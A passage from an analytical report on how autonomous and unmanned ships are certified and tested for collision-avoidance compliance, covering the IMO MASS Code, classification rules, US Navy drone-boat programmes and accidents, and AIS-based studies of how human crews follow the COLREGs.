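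The Code also calls for software that is "explainable at all stages of its operational life". Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network if nobody could explain why it chose a particular turn. The rest of the provision is easier to satisfy because it concerns whether the relevant staff understand the technology, data sources and design documents. If that understanding is enough, a well-documented learned planner might qualify. The administration would have to decide which reading to apply.

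Software updates can lead to a further survey if they count as major modifications, such as changes that may affect a system's "compatibility, security and stability". A retrained planner might not fit any of these descriptions and still turn later than before. Other provisions require the owner to re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, and to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if the concept changes. None of these provisions requires the owner to test the new version in a new set of encounters, although the tests passed by the earlier version are little evidence of how the new one will behave.

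### How classification societies and governments fill the gap

An administration may let a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, issue the certificates on its behalf. The societies also publish their own technical rules, which can be more detailed than the Code or apply to vessels outside it.

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued new classification requirements in early December 2026. According to *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026), they apply to commercial and government vessels under 500 gross tons that normally have nobody aboard. These include many survey boats and patrol craft that are too small for the Code. Owners of vessels shorter than 24 metres can choose between full classification and independent third-party certification.

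The ABS requirements are goal-based too. Schuler lists safety objectives and functional requirements for structure, machinery, onboard systems, autonomous and remote control, and fallback arrangements. The emphasis is on showing that a vessel can cope with breakdowns when no one is aboard to repair them. Breakdowns are a real danger, but a vessel with reliable engines can still turn the wrong way in a crossing situation.

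The look-out requirements of DNV and Bureau Veritas are more specific, and an inspector can test them directly. But a ship that perceives a target correctly can still choose a bad manoeuvre.

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme went furthest in testing the manoeuvres themselves. Bonser's proposed AMC test would also specify passing distances.

| Rules or scheme | Vessels | Prescribed encounters | How assessors judge a pass |
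|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages | None | Criteria agreed with the flag administration |
| ABS requirements | Crewless vessels under 500 gross tons | None reported by Schuler | Safety objectives and functional requirements |
| MEGURI2040 | Four ships on Japanese domestic routes | 84 basic scenarios, plus local and special ones | Nautical experts review 13 measures of each run, then inspectors go to sea |
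| AMC test (proposed) | Any, simulated in three sizes | 80 scenarios | A checklist, with minimum distances of 2, 1.5 and 1 miles in the first crossing |

The Japanese approach is a reasonable compromise. Every planner faces the same basic encounters, so the results are comparable, and experts can allow for circumstances that a fixed-distance rule leaves out. But the experts sometimes disagreed, and another country using the same 84 scenarios with its own captains might reach different verdicts. Using Bonser's distances would remove much of that variation, but a planner that passed at 1.9 miles for a good reason would fail.

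### The case for goals without numbers

The arguments for keeping numbers out of the COLREGs apply to the Code too, because no single figure would suit every ship and sea area or stay right as equipment changed. The Code also describes itself as "technology neutral", and one of its objectives is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. Delegations repeated that concern in May.

There is also very little evidence from ships in service to support a numerical limit. If the committee had set a minimum CPA in 2026, it would have had to rely on mariners' rules of thumb or industry opinion. A voluntary code with general goals lets ships start operating under supervision and produce the missing data.

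Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, also presents the Code favourably, as a move from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported operation. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society that earns fees from classifying ships and has an interest in a system that leaves the detailed rules to such societies. The description is still accurate, because the Code assumes throughout that a person can take over.

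### The case against

The main objection is that ships approved under different criteria share the same water. A watchkeeper who meets an autonomous ship off Singapore has no practical way to know whether the ship's administration required it to pass at half a mile or 2 miles, or how early it was expected to turn. The COLREGs work because each ship's actions are predictable to the other, and separate private agreements between owners and governments could weaken that. Owners can also choose where to register their ships, so an administration with demanding criteria may lose business to one with looser criteria.

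At the May session, delegations warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships effectively. An official without specialist staff would have trouble telling whether 20,000 simulated encounters were a fair sample or had been chosen to avoid the difficult ones. The official would probably rely on a classification society or on the applicant's own analysis.

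IMO has recognised a similar difficulty with the many provisions in its binding instruments that a ship must meet "to the satisfaction of the Administration". In May the committee agreed to bring forward work on guidelines for applying them. The MASS Code uses the same phrase repeatedly. At the same session, Austria and other states said performance standards were urgently needed for artificial intelligence in navigation and other ship equipment. Some delegations thought it too early to start at the next session, and the committee invited a proposal for a voluntary instrument at a later session.

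The committee's work on hull strength shows that goals and detailed rules can coexist. IMO sets goals for the construction of bulk carriers and oil tankers, classification societies write the detailed structural rules, and auditors check whether those rules meet the goals. In May, the committee approved an audit of 14 organisations and confirmed that the Indonesian society BKI had corrected ten failings from an earlier audit. The MASS Code's chapters on certification and approval contain no equivalent check on how a society or an administration tests collision avoidance.

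The comparison suggests that the Code's weakness is more the lack of specific requirements beneath its goals than the goals themselves. Administrations could keep different figures for different waters and still publish them, use a common core of test encounters, and let outsiders examine the results. The present Code permits all of this but does not require it.

### When will the code become binding?

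The committee has fallen behind its original schedule. In November 2022, it aimed to have a voluntary code in effect in 2025 and a mandatory one in force on 1 January 2028, according to the International Regulations Commission's *International Maritime Organisation Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 106)* (2023). The voluntary code was a year late. IMO now plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS.

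Several delegations called 2032 unrealistic in May and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, which it could revisit later. If the delegations are right, administrations could be approving ships under a voluntary code for nearly ten years.

The committee has set up an "experience-building phase" for the intervening period, in which governments and industry will report how the Code works in practice. It will use the results to write the mandatory version. The working group ran out of time in May before discussing how the phase should operate. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea had asked for standardised data and strict deadlines.

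The committee left these questions to its next session, tentatively scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December it has not decided them. The draft instructions for that session include designing a reporting template, choosing its data fields and specifying a central store for the results. For collision avoidance, the useful fields would be the type of each encounter, the range at which the ship acted, the CPA and the reason for any human takeover. If the template collects only general comments on the Code, the drafters will have little more evidence for a numerical threshold in 2028 than they have now.

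## How do navies test their unmanned surface vessels?

The MASS Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so a navy can send an unmanned surface vessel (USV) to sea without a MASS certificate. The navy writes its own requirements, decides what counts as a pass and accepts the vessel. The COLREGs still apply, and the crew of a merchant ship that meets a naval USV will expect it to manoeuvre like any other vessel.

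### What a navy may change

Rule 1 allows for vessels of "special construction or purpose", such as an aircraft carrier, which cannot carry a masthead light above the middle of its flight deck. If a government determines that such a vessel can't fully meet the rules on lights, shapes or sound-signalling equipment, the vessel must comply with them as closely as possible.

In the United States, section 1605 of Title 33 of the U.S. Code gives this decision to the Secretary of the Navy for the Navy's own vessels. The Secretary must certify that full compliance would interfere with the vessel's special function, certify which arrangement comes closest to the rules, and publish a notice. One certificate can cover a whole class. Under section 1606, the Secretary may also give warships extra signal lights and whistle signals, which should be hard to mistake for the standard ones. Neither section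 covers course, speed or look-out, so a naval USV that must give way in a crossing has the same duty as a civilian vessel.

The Federal Register's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008) records the Navy's use of section 1605 for four USVs. Their masthead lights were 0.40 metres to starboard of the centreline. An obstruction hid a light from ships almost directly to port, between 271 and 278 degrees from the bow. The three lights that identify a vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre (red, white and red in a vertical line) were only 0.49 metres apart, and the lowest was 0.85 metres out of line when seen from the side.

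These lights should be at least 1 metre apart even on a small vessel. The human eye can separate two lights about a sixtieth of a degree apart. Seen from ahead, the certified lights would therefore start to merge at about 0.9 nautical miles, compared with 1.9 miles at the standard spacing. A crew further away might not recognise the pattern, which matters because Rule 18 gives them different duties towards a restricted vessel and an ordinary one. Another autonomous vessel's camera could also fail to detect the pattern. The Navy intended the notice to warn mariners, but published it four months after approving the certificate.

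A USV may also have to change rulebooks during a voyage. Domestic inland rules replace the COLREGs inside the lines that divide American harbours and rivers from the high seas. Under the inland rules, a vessel sounds one short blast to propose a port-to-port pass, and the other vessel should answer it. At sea, the same blast means the vessel is turning to starboard. Section 1604 requires American vessels in another country's territorial waters to follow the COLREGs except where local law conflicts with them. A trial entirely offshore would not show whether the software switches rules in the right place.

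### Vessel, warship or equipment?

Rule 3 defines a vessel as a craft that can serve as transport. It is hard to deny that a USV with a 25-ton payload meets this definition, and the 2008 notice called the four boats "vessels of the Navy". One could still argue that a small drone boat, which carries nobody, is equipment or a weapon like a torpedo. That argument is stronger for a boat full of explosives that makes a single trip.

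Whether a USV counts as a warship depends on how one reads Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, a warship belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their markings, has a commissioned officer in command, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". Read literally, the last condition seems to rule out a boat with nobody aboard. On a looser reading, the crew can be ashore, since the treaty does not specify where they must be and sailors at a remote console are under the same discipline. A USV's status affects whether a foreign state may board it and what the USV may lawfully do in a war. It makes little difference to collision avoidance, because the steering rules bind warships and other vessels alike.

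In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that the US Navy was considering USVs that a contractor would own and operate. Such a vessel would be hard to classify as a warship, because it would not belong to the armed forces and might have no commissioned officer in command. The Navy might also be unable to certify its lights, because section 1605 gives that power over non-Navy American vessels to the department in charge of the Coast Guard.

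### Long voyages with few recorded encounters

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the American series of large USVs in 2010 with ACTUV, a project to build a crewless ship that could trail submarines. In early 2015 its contractor, Leidos, put the prototype software on a work boat, which sailed 35 nautical miles along the Mississippi coast using radar and a chart, with no planned waypoints. The 40-metre *Sea Hunter* followed in 2016. By January 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back, with people boarding only briefly to check its machinery.

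The Hawaii voyage was an impressive test of endurance, but it provided limited evidence of compliance with the COLREGs. If *Sea Hunter* met another ship every 200 kilometres, the rate assumed earlier for quiet ocean, it had about 42 encounters on the round trip of about 8,400 kilometres. Even if it handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate under the 3/n rule would be about 7%.

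The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the next programme, Ghost Fleet Overlord. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), the programme produced four vessels at a cost of about $370 million over three years, and passed them to the Navy after a final demonstration in December 2021. The planned sea tests had separate exercises for the open ocean, light traffic, heavy traffic, compliance with the COLREGs, rough seas and poor visibility. Separate exercises make faults easier to locate, but the hardest cases combine several conditions, such as three ships converging in haze.

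Two Overlord vessels, *Ranger* and *Nomad*, travelled from the Gulf of Mexico to California through the Panama Canal in 2020 and 2021. *Ranger* covered about 4,700 nautical miles, 97% of them under automatic control, and *Nomad* covered about 4,400 at 98%. As on the *Suzaku*, the distance not under automatic control could include the hardest part of the voyage. For *Ranger*, that distance was about 141 nautical miles, enough to include the canal and several harbour approaches.

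*Ranger*, *Mariner*, *Sea Hunter* and *Seahawk* spent five months in the Pacific for a 2023 exercise and returned in January 2024. Safety personnel aboard the Overlord vessels, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, disabled them 13 times during the exercise, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Unmanned Official Optimistic On USV Testing and Improvements To Fix Autonomy*. Even if both vessels were under way for the entire five months, that averages at least one intervention per vessel about every 23 days. The interventions had more than one kind of cause, so they should not all be counted as breaches of the COLREGs.

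### From large ships to a marketplace

The Navy originally planned to follow these prototypes with two programmes, the Large and the Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (LUSV and MUSV). Members of Congress worried about whether engines could run for weeks without maintenance and whether the autonomy was mature. To address the first concern, they required a diesel generator to run for 720 hours without human intervention or maintenance before the LUSV could enter formal development. NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, reported that a generator had done so after 100 hours of preliminary running.

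This requirement is a good model for others, although it doesn't test whether a ship will turn the right way. It specifies a quantity and a threshold, and it forbids help that would make the result meaningless. A similar requirement for the COLREGs might require a vessel to complete 300 encounters of stated kinds with no takeovers and no wrong-way turns.

In 2025 the Navy merged the two programmes into the Modular Attack Surface Craft. It cancelled that competition in 2026 and opened a "marketplace" for medium USVs instead. Gassler and Trinque said industry's technology was mature enough for the Navy to skip further government-funded prototypes. A company that completes a demonstration at sea can receive a production contract without competing for it again.

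DARPA meanwhile continued with NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship). Its vessel, *Defiant*, is about 55 metres long and has no accommodation for people. According to a Navy budget document quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Navy planned to take over the vessel during the 2026 fiscal year and use it to test equipment and tactics. Leaving out the bridge and cabins saves space and money, but it also removes the usual place for a safety crew. The people who stopped the Overlord vessels 13 times were on board, whereas anyone intervening on *Defiant* would normally have to do so over a radio link, which is a weaker safeguard if the link is faulty.

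### The 2026 sea trials

The US Navy's marketplace for medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs) opened on 26 March 2026. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*, lists some of the minimum requirements. A vessel must carry 25 tons for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots and survive sea state 7, in which waves are 6 to 9 metres high. For collision avoidance, the notice quoted in TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* requires "fully autonomous operations both day and night in varying weather conditions complying with COLREGs". An inspector can measure range directly, but would need a definition of "complying" to check the collision-avoidance requirement.

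The definition may be in the test plan that the Navy attached to the solicitation. The trials cover perception, situational awareness, COLREGs compliance and long missions, according to Govly's summary, *Navy Solicitation for Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV) Prototype Development and Testing* (2026). The company under test supplies the other vessels in the encounters, runs the tests and reports the data, under government oversight.

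This arrangement is quick and spares the Navy from providing a fleet of target ships, but it gives a great deal of influence to companies with a strong interest in the result. The U.S. Navy (2026) promised $15 million and eligibility for production to each company that passed. A company could honestly follow the test plan and still choose target boats with large radar echoes and predictable crews. The Navy could reduce this problem by providing some of the target boats itself and keeping their manoeuvres secret until the day of the test.

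DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Navy also asked bidders to submit a test plan. If those plans described the encounters, officials had a chance to object before the trials began if the encounters were too easy.

The US Navy chose seven companies on 29 May and planned to begin testing in June. By 30 September it had awarded production agreements to three of them (Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic) and announced plans for 30 vessels, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). It is unclear from the awards alone whether the other four failed on the COLREGs, failed on something else or had not finished testing.

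The schedule left little time to gather the evidence needed. MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) reported in mid-June that Saronic's first *Marauder*, a 180-foot vessel with a top speed above 25 knots, was only then entering on-water trials. If a company staged 300 varied encounters in the following three months and its vessel passed every one, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, even if those encounters were a fair sample. At that rate, thirty such vessels, each with 1,000 encounters a year, could fail 300 times a year. If the company had tested only 30 encounters, they could fail 3,000 times a year.

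Simulation and continued testing could narrow that range, and the Navy has paid for relevant work, including Heistand and Payne's scoring method. The Navy is still buying vessels, so it could improve the test plan between rounds. Washington Technology's *Navy teases next step in key drone boat program* (2026) reported plans for an August round for higher-capacity vessels.

Medium USVs are already leaving the experimental fleet. According to SOFX, *Seahawk* joined the operational fleet in April 2026 and was due to sail with an aircraft carrier group. In October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported the first deployment of a medium USV. *Sea Hunter* and *Seahawk* had already crossed the Pacific in 2023, so "first" presumably means the first as part of the regular fleet.

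Little is public about how the Navy reached its decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, completed a review of the Navy's autonomous vessels in March 2025, but that report is classified. In a public summary, GAO reported officials' complaints that a lack of formal responsibilities was creating "inefficiencies and confusion". This matters for the COLREGs because someone has to be responsible for setting the pass mark, and the office that buys a vessel wants it delivered, while the squadron that operates it has to deal with how it behaves.

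### Two accidents off California

The clearest public evidence of failure comes from small drone boats. In August 2025, Jeans reported for Reuters on two accidents during Navy tests off California that summer. The boats came from BlackSea Technologies and Saronic, which were competing for the Pentagon's drone-boat business.

In July, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the struck boat as adrift and the other as approaching from starboard at high speed. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical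 attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents were caused by a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

| Accident | Control or communication fault | Rule-following fault |
|---|---|---|
| Craft accelerates under tow | Yes, according to Jeans's source | None apparent; the craft was not choosing how to avoid another vessel |
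| Moving boat hits stalled boat | Yes, according to Jeans's source | Possible, but nobody has published what the moving boat detected or planned |

In the collision, the stalled boat had the other on its starboard side, so the geometry alone would make it the give-way vessel under Rule 15 of the COLREGs. But if it could not manoeuvre, it was "not under command", and Rule 18 required the moving boat to keep clear. Software that used only bearings and courses would then have assigned the duty to keep clear to the wrong boat.

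The moving boat would also have had little help in detecting that the other boat was not under command. A vessel not under command normally shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, but Rule 27 excuses most vessels under 12 metres, and Saronic's boat, the *Corsair*, is about 7 metres long. A USV therefore needs to treat any boat stopped in its path as possibly unable to move.

Even a perfect planner would not have prevented the collision if the message carrying the stalled boat's position failed to arrive, or if a command to stop did not reach the engine. Investigators could distinguish these cases using logs of what the sensors detected, what course the planner chose, and what the rudder and engine did. If the planner chose to slow down and the engine kept running, a hardware test with delayed and missing messages might fix the problem, but more COLREGs scenarios in a simulator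 would not.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. The pause shows that officials were concerned, but it does not establish the cause, and L3Harris defended its product's safety. Saronic later won a production contract worth more than $400 million for the *Corsair*.

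Later tests of small boats have been publicised more fully than they have been documented. HII delivered two 25-foot boats for the Marine Corps in December 2025, after contractor demonstrations, government-led autonomy assessments and trials in degraded conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit recognised the project as complete, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026). After the California accidents, the testers were right to include degraded conditions, but readers would need to know which links or sensors were degraded and how the boats responded to judge the result.

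### The British comparison

Britain's MAXCMAS project published more about its encounters and how assessors judged them than the American programs did, although its intended test vessel, the ARCIMS boat, is much smaller than the American medium USVs. The American programs have logged more distance and more experience with large vessels. Neither country has released sea-trial results that give the passing distance, the action taken and any human intervention for each encounter.

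Mine clearance also changes the boat's legal status. Rule 3 classes a vessel clearing mines as "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", so power-driven vessels have to keep out of its way. On the way to the minefield, the boat is an ordinary power-driven vessel and must give way to a ship crossing from starboard. The software therefore has to respond differently to the same encounter while the boat is clearing mines.

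Other ships may not notice when an unmanned boat switches from transit to mine clearance. Mine-clearance vessels show three green lights or three black balls to warn others to stay at least 1,000 metres away, but boats under 12 metres need not show them. A thorough trial would repeat each encounter with the boat in transit and clearing mines, and check whether approaching crews understood which it was doing.

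### Missions that pull against the rules

Some naval orders make a USV harder to see, and others limit its view or its room to turn. Gassler and Trinque expect unmanned vessels to provide "scouting, screening, harassment, and attrition functions" for the fleet. A scout tries to avoid notice. A vessel sent to harass another may deliberately come close, although Rule 8 requires it to pass at a safe distance.

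A naval USV can switch off its AIS transmitter without breaking a steering rule, because the COLREGs do not require AIS. SOLAS does, but its navigation chapter exempts warships and naval auxiliaries. Nearby ships lose a useful warning when the USV stops transmitting, but the USV can still receive their AIS signals without emitting anything.

Sailing without lights is different, because Rule 20 requires them from sunset to sunrise. Suppose the target in the worked encounter is an unlit USV, crossing from a merchant ship's starboard side on a clear night. The USV's cameras can detect the merchant ship's lights, so the two vessels may count as "in sight of one another". If so, the merchant ship must give way to a vessel that her crew cannot see.

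The second stage of Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act once it is clear that the other ship is not giving way, and there is good reason to expect this when a USV is running without lights. Its software should probably treat the vessel as unseen and move it away early. A planner tuned to hold course until the last few minutes would be dangerous here, even if it had passed every test with the lights on.

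Radio silence also affects the look-out. The 2026 notice requires a medium USV to stop all radio-frequency emissions on command and keep operating autonomously, with a passive mode for its perception system. The USV cannot use radar in this mode. If a 25-knot USV meets a 12-knot ship head-on, they close at 37 knots. A radar detection at 8 miles would give the USV 13 minutes, while a camera detection at 2 miles would give it just over three. Slowing to 8 knots would raise that to six minutes. Rule 6 calls for this kind of adjustment, but it may defeat the purpose of a fast mission.

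The legality of switching off a working radar in peacetime is debatable. Rule 7 requires proper use of radar "if fitted and operational", and Rule 5 requires a look-out by all available means appropriate to the circumstances. The stronger reading is that a radar switched off under an order of silence is still operational, though a navy could argue that it is not available. Silence also stops the USV from reporting to its operator, so no one ashore would know that it needed help. The Navy's tests should therefore include encounters in passive mode, with small wooden boats as well as ships that broadcast AIS.

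The notice also calls for vessels that obey "keep out and keep in zones", but these zones can block a correct manoeuvre. In the worked encounter, the 30-degree turn to starboard takes own ship 1.1 miles east of her original track before the ships are closest. If her orders keep her within half a mile of that track, she reaches the boundary after five minutes. Turning back to north there reduces the CPA from 1.04 to 0.45 miles. The designer has to decide whether to let the software take the ship across the boundary. The designer should allow this if the zone only marks a patrol area, but perhaps not if there are mines on the other side.

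### Who may authorise a departure?

A commander who wants to stay hidden may depart from the regulations under Rule 2 only if discovery would itself put the vessel in immediate danger and the departure is necessary.

The Navy might try to use a section 1605 certificate, arguing that stealth is the vessel's special function and that lights interfere with it. That argument may satisfy the first part of the section, but the vessel must still comply as closely as possible with the normal lighting rules, and the Navy must publish a notice. This procedure suits a permanent change to a lamp's position, not a secret order to turn every lamp off. No certificate could cover a breach of the steering rules or the look-out rule.

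In practice, the mission commander may decide whether a boat runs without lights. A naval order can determine who is accountable to the navy for that decision, but it does not change what the COLREGs require or what the crew of a passing trawler expects. If the boat hits a merchant ship, the ship's owner can sue the United States under the Public Vessels Act, and a court would use the COLREGs to assess blame.

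Gassler and Trinque say medium USVs can take on a "higher Acceptable Level of Risk" than the Navy's planned frigate. That is reasonable when the risk is losing an uncrewed vessel to enemy fire, but it is a poor reason to accept more collisions, because the people most likely to be hurt are aboard the other ship.

The software could at least make these decisions traceable by requiring an order from a named officer before switching off lights or radar, and recording the order and the reason. It could also turn the lights and radar back on when another vessel comes within a set distance. Someone would have to choose that distance, and an adversary could make the vessel reveal itself by sending a fishing boat towards it.

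## How well do human mariners follow the rules?

The MASS Code's benchmark for an autonomous ship is the safety expected of a conventional one, and naval USVs share the water with conventional ships. Testers of either kind of vessel therefore need to know what ordinary crews do when two ships meet. AIS records and accident statistics each provide part of the answer, but people often draw stronger conclusions from accident statistics than the data support.

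### What AIS records show

Rule 8 gives no numbers, so Hagen and colleagues looked for them in records from three areas off Norway. From 28,421 encounters between 2018 and 2021, they kept 782 in which a vessel clearly manoeuvred as the rules require. In these, ships passed an average of 0.48 nautical miles apart when crossing, 0.54 when overtaking and 0.32 when meeting head-on.

The ships turned early but not far. In crossings, they acted 41 minutes before the closest point of approach on average, or 18 minutes if the most open waters are left out. Two-thirds of the head-on turns were between 5 and 15 degrees, and 99% were under 30. Hardly any ships slowed down, and only 27 of the 782 encounters included a speed change of more than about 2 knots.

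Olindersson, Janson and Dahlman, in *Maritime Traffic Situations in Bornholmsgat*, examined one day of traffic in December 2013 in a busy strait between Sweden and the Danish island of Bornholm. They found 421 encounters in which ships passed within 1.5 miles of each other. They also summarised older studies, including two of the Dover Strait and one in which cadets recorded encounters from aboard ship.

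| Waters | Encounters | Average passing distance in crossings | Typical avoiding action in crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2018–21 | 782 | 0.48 miles | Mostly 5° to 30°, 41 minutes before the CPA |
| Bornholmsgat, one day in 2013 | 421 | 1.03 miles | 16° at 5.7 miles |
| Dover Strait, one day (2007 study) | 175 | 0.58 miles | – |
| Dover Strait ferries (2008 study) | 62 | 0.7 miles astern or 1 mile ahead | 18° at 3.5 miles |
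| Ships with cadets aboard (1996 study) | 1,053 | 1 mile, all encounters | 20°, 10 minutes before the CPA, all encounters |

The average passing distances are hard to compare because each team chose its own cut-off for which passes to count. The 2007 Dover study counted only ships that passed within 0.8 miles, so its average could not have exceeded 0.8 miles, however careful the crews were. If a tester used one of these averages as a pass mark, the pass mark would depend partly on that study's cut-off.

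The turns are more consistent. The averages are all 20 degrees or less, while a standard handbook recommends at least 30. In the worked encounter, the average Bornholmsgat turn of 16 degrees, made at 5.7 miles, would give a CPA of 0.79 miles. Own ship would turn about 20 minutes before the collision, well ahead of the 12 minutes required by Bonser's proposed test, but would fail the test's distance requirement even for the smallest vessels. Bonser's industry sources may therefore recommend wider margins than crews usually keep.

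### How often do crews break the rules?

One vessel changed course in 31 of the Bornholmsgat crossings, turning to port in 11 of them. Rule 14 requires ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard, but only when there is a risk of collision. Neither ship turned in 35 of the 48 head-on encounters, and these pairs passed 1.05 miles apart on average and never closer than 0.54 miles. Olindersson and colleagues concluded that compliance seemed good, except that the turns were small. A tester who thought that risk began when ships would pass within 1 mile of each other would rate compliance lower.

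*AIS-based Collision Avoidance Behaviour Assessment* (2025), from the German research centre Fraunhofer CML, covers 305 encounters of the *Maersk Brownsville* in 2023. It classes eight as non-compliant, five of them through the ship's own fault, and lists two near misses. For the *Weser Stahl*, Fraunhofer CML counted five non-compliant encounters out of 120, all the other vessel's fault. About 3% of the two ships' combined encounters were therefore non-compliant. But 395 of the 425 encounters were overtakings and none were head-on, and two ships provide little evidence about the world's fleet.

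Figures like these would still be useful if the same software assessed an autonomous vessel on the same route. By the 3/n rule, the autonomous vessel would need about 180 representative encounters without a fault to show that it broke the rules less often than the *Maersk Brownsville*.

Over a year in the port of Rotterdam, about 14% of overtaking ships took no avoiding action and about 87% of the ships being overtaken manoeuvred to cooperate, according to *Ship behavior during encounters in ports and waterways based on AIS data*. Under Rule 17 alone, most of those stand-on ships acted wrongly, but Rule 9 allows a ship in a narrow channel to agree to an overtaking by whistle signal and make room for it. AIS does not record whistles, so the data cannot show which manoeuvres were agreed this way.

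### What the tracks leave out

AIS does not record radio conversations. Hagen and colleagues discarded turns to port in head-on encounters and by give-way vessels in crossings, partly because the crews might have agreed on them by radio. Discarding them makes sense for a study of normal compliant behaviour, but it also removes genuine breaches, so the study's 782 encounters cannot be used to calculate a violation rate.

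The tracks also don't record visibility. A ship that holds her course with another vessel on her port side may be standing on correctly in clear weather or neglecting Rule 19 in fog, and her track would look the same either way. Testers could add weather records, but a fog bank can be much smaller than the area a weather station covers.

A track also cannot show why a ship turned. It may have reached a planned waypoint or been avoiding a yacht without AIS. Hagen and colleagues inspected the encounters by hand and dropped the doubtful ones. The ship's reported status can also be wrong, because an officer has to enter it manually and a trawler's crew may forget to report that they are fishing.

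### Where "75 to 96 percent" comes from

Papers on autonomous ships often begin with the claim that human error causes 75 to 96% of maritime accidents. *Skill and Knowledge Limitations in Marine Casualties* (McCallum, Forsythe and colleagues, 2000) attributes the range to a 1995 U.S. Coast Guard document. A U.S. Coast Guard (1995) magazine article from the same year put the share of casualties caused by people at "up to 80 percent".

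*Improving Incident Investigation through Inclusion of Human Factors* (Rothblum, Wheal and colleagues, 2002) lists separate studies beneath the range. Human error contributed to 75% of fires and explosions, 79% of towing-vessel groundings, 84 to 88% of tanker accidents and 89 to 96% of collisions. The range therefore seems to take its lowest and highest figures from different kinds of accident. Rothblum and colleagues also wrote that human error caused the accidents "at least in part", a qualification that Bonser omits.

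The share of accidents attributed to human error depends heavily on whether the error must be the primary cause or only be involved. Baker and McCafferty, in *ABS Review and Analysis of Accident Databases*, found that human error was the primary cause of about 46% of 71,470 accidents in American records. From Australian, Canadian and British reports, they estimated that 80 to 85% of accidents involved human error. But their tables for those countries count causes rather than accidents. If one accident has four human causes and another has a single mechanical one, 80% of the causes are human but only half the accidents involve human error.

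Mohovic repeats the 85% figure in *Deficiencies in learning COLREGs and new teaching methodology for nautical engineering students*, taking it from another paper and using wording very close to Baker and McCafferty's. Wróbel (2021) devotes a whole article, *Searching for the origins of the myth*, to the similar figure of 80%.

"Human error" also includes mistakes by people outside the crew. In an analysis of American accident reports from 1975 to 2017, announced by the University of the Basque Country, human error accounted for 75% of accidents, but crew error for only 46%. Rothblum and colleagues count mistakes by managers and equipment designers as human error. One of their examples is the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground partly because nothing at the helm showed that the steering was still on autopilot. By that definition, a collision caused by a programming mistake on a crewless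 ship is also human error.

The statistics are good evidence that people's decisions play a part in most accidents, but they do not show that removing the crew would prevent 75 to 96% of accidents. They leave out the accidents that crews prevented, and they do not include an error rate per encounter that a tester could compare with that of software.

### The claim about rule violations

A related claim is that 56% of major collisions involve violations of the COLREGs. Du and colleagues attribute it to *Autonomous ship collision avoidance navigation concepts, technologies and techniques*, by Statheros, Howells and McDonald-Maier. That paper reviews collision-avoidance methods rather than accidents, so the figure probably came from somewhere else. Bonser repeats it without giving the number of collisions, the period or a definition of "violation". The figure is too poorly documented to use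 as a benchmark.

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed more than 1,600 collisions, groundings and other incidents from 1994 to 2003. According to a summary by the insurer Standard Club (2009), every collision involved a breach of the COLREGs, and 66% involved a poor look-out by eye or radar. The gap between 56% and 100% may come mostly from what each count included. Rules 2, 5, 7 and 8 are so broad that an investigator can find a breach in almost any collision between two working ships.

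Neither percentage shows how dangerous a breach is, because neither includes the breaches that ended harmlessly. Suppose ships breach a rule in 3% of encounters and collide in one encounter in 100,000, always after a breach. Every collision would involve a breach, but only one breach in 3,000 would lead to a collision. Demirel and Bayer, in *Further Studies On The COLREGs (Collision Regulations)*, acknowledge that they have no reliable study of accidents directly related to how crews apply the rules.

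### How investigators judged the *Cuyahoga*

On a clear night in 1978, the Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga* turned in front of the cargo ship *Santa Cruz II* on Chesapeake Bay, and eleven Coast Guardsmen died in the collision. The crews had seen each other's vessels by eye and on radar, so a track of the collision would show the turn but little to explain it.

Rothblum and colleagues explain the collision by reconstructing what the people aboard the cutter believed. The captain misread the *Santa Cruz II*'s lights, misjudged her size and heading, and thought the cutter was well clear. The crew realised what was happening but assumed that the captain saw it too and had a reason for his order. The cutter was also short-staffed, so fatigue and overwork may have affected everyone's judgement. Rothblum and colleagues treat the staffing as a possible management error.

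An investigator of an autonomous vessel would need to separate perception errors from planning errors in the same way and ask whether a remote operator noticed the danger and did nothing.

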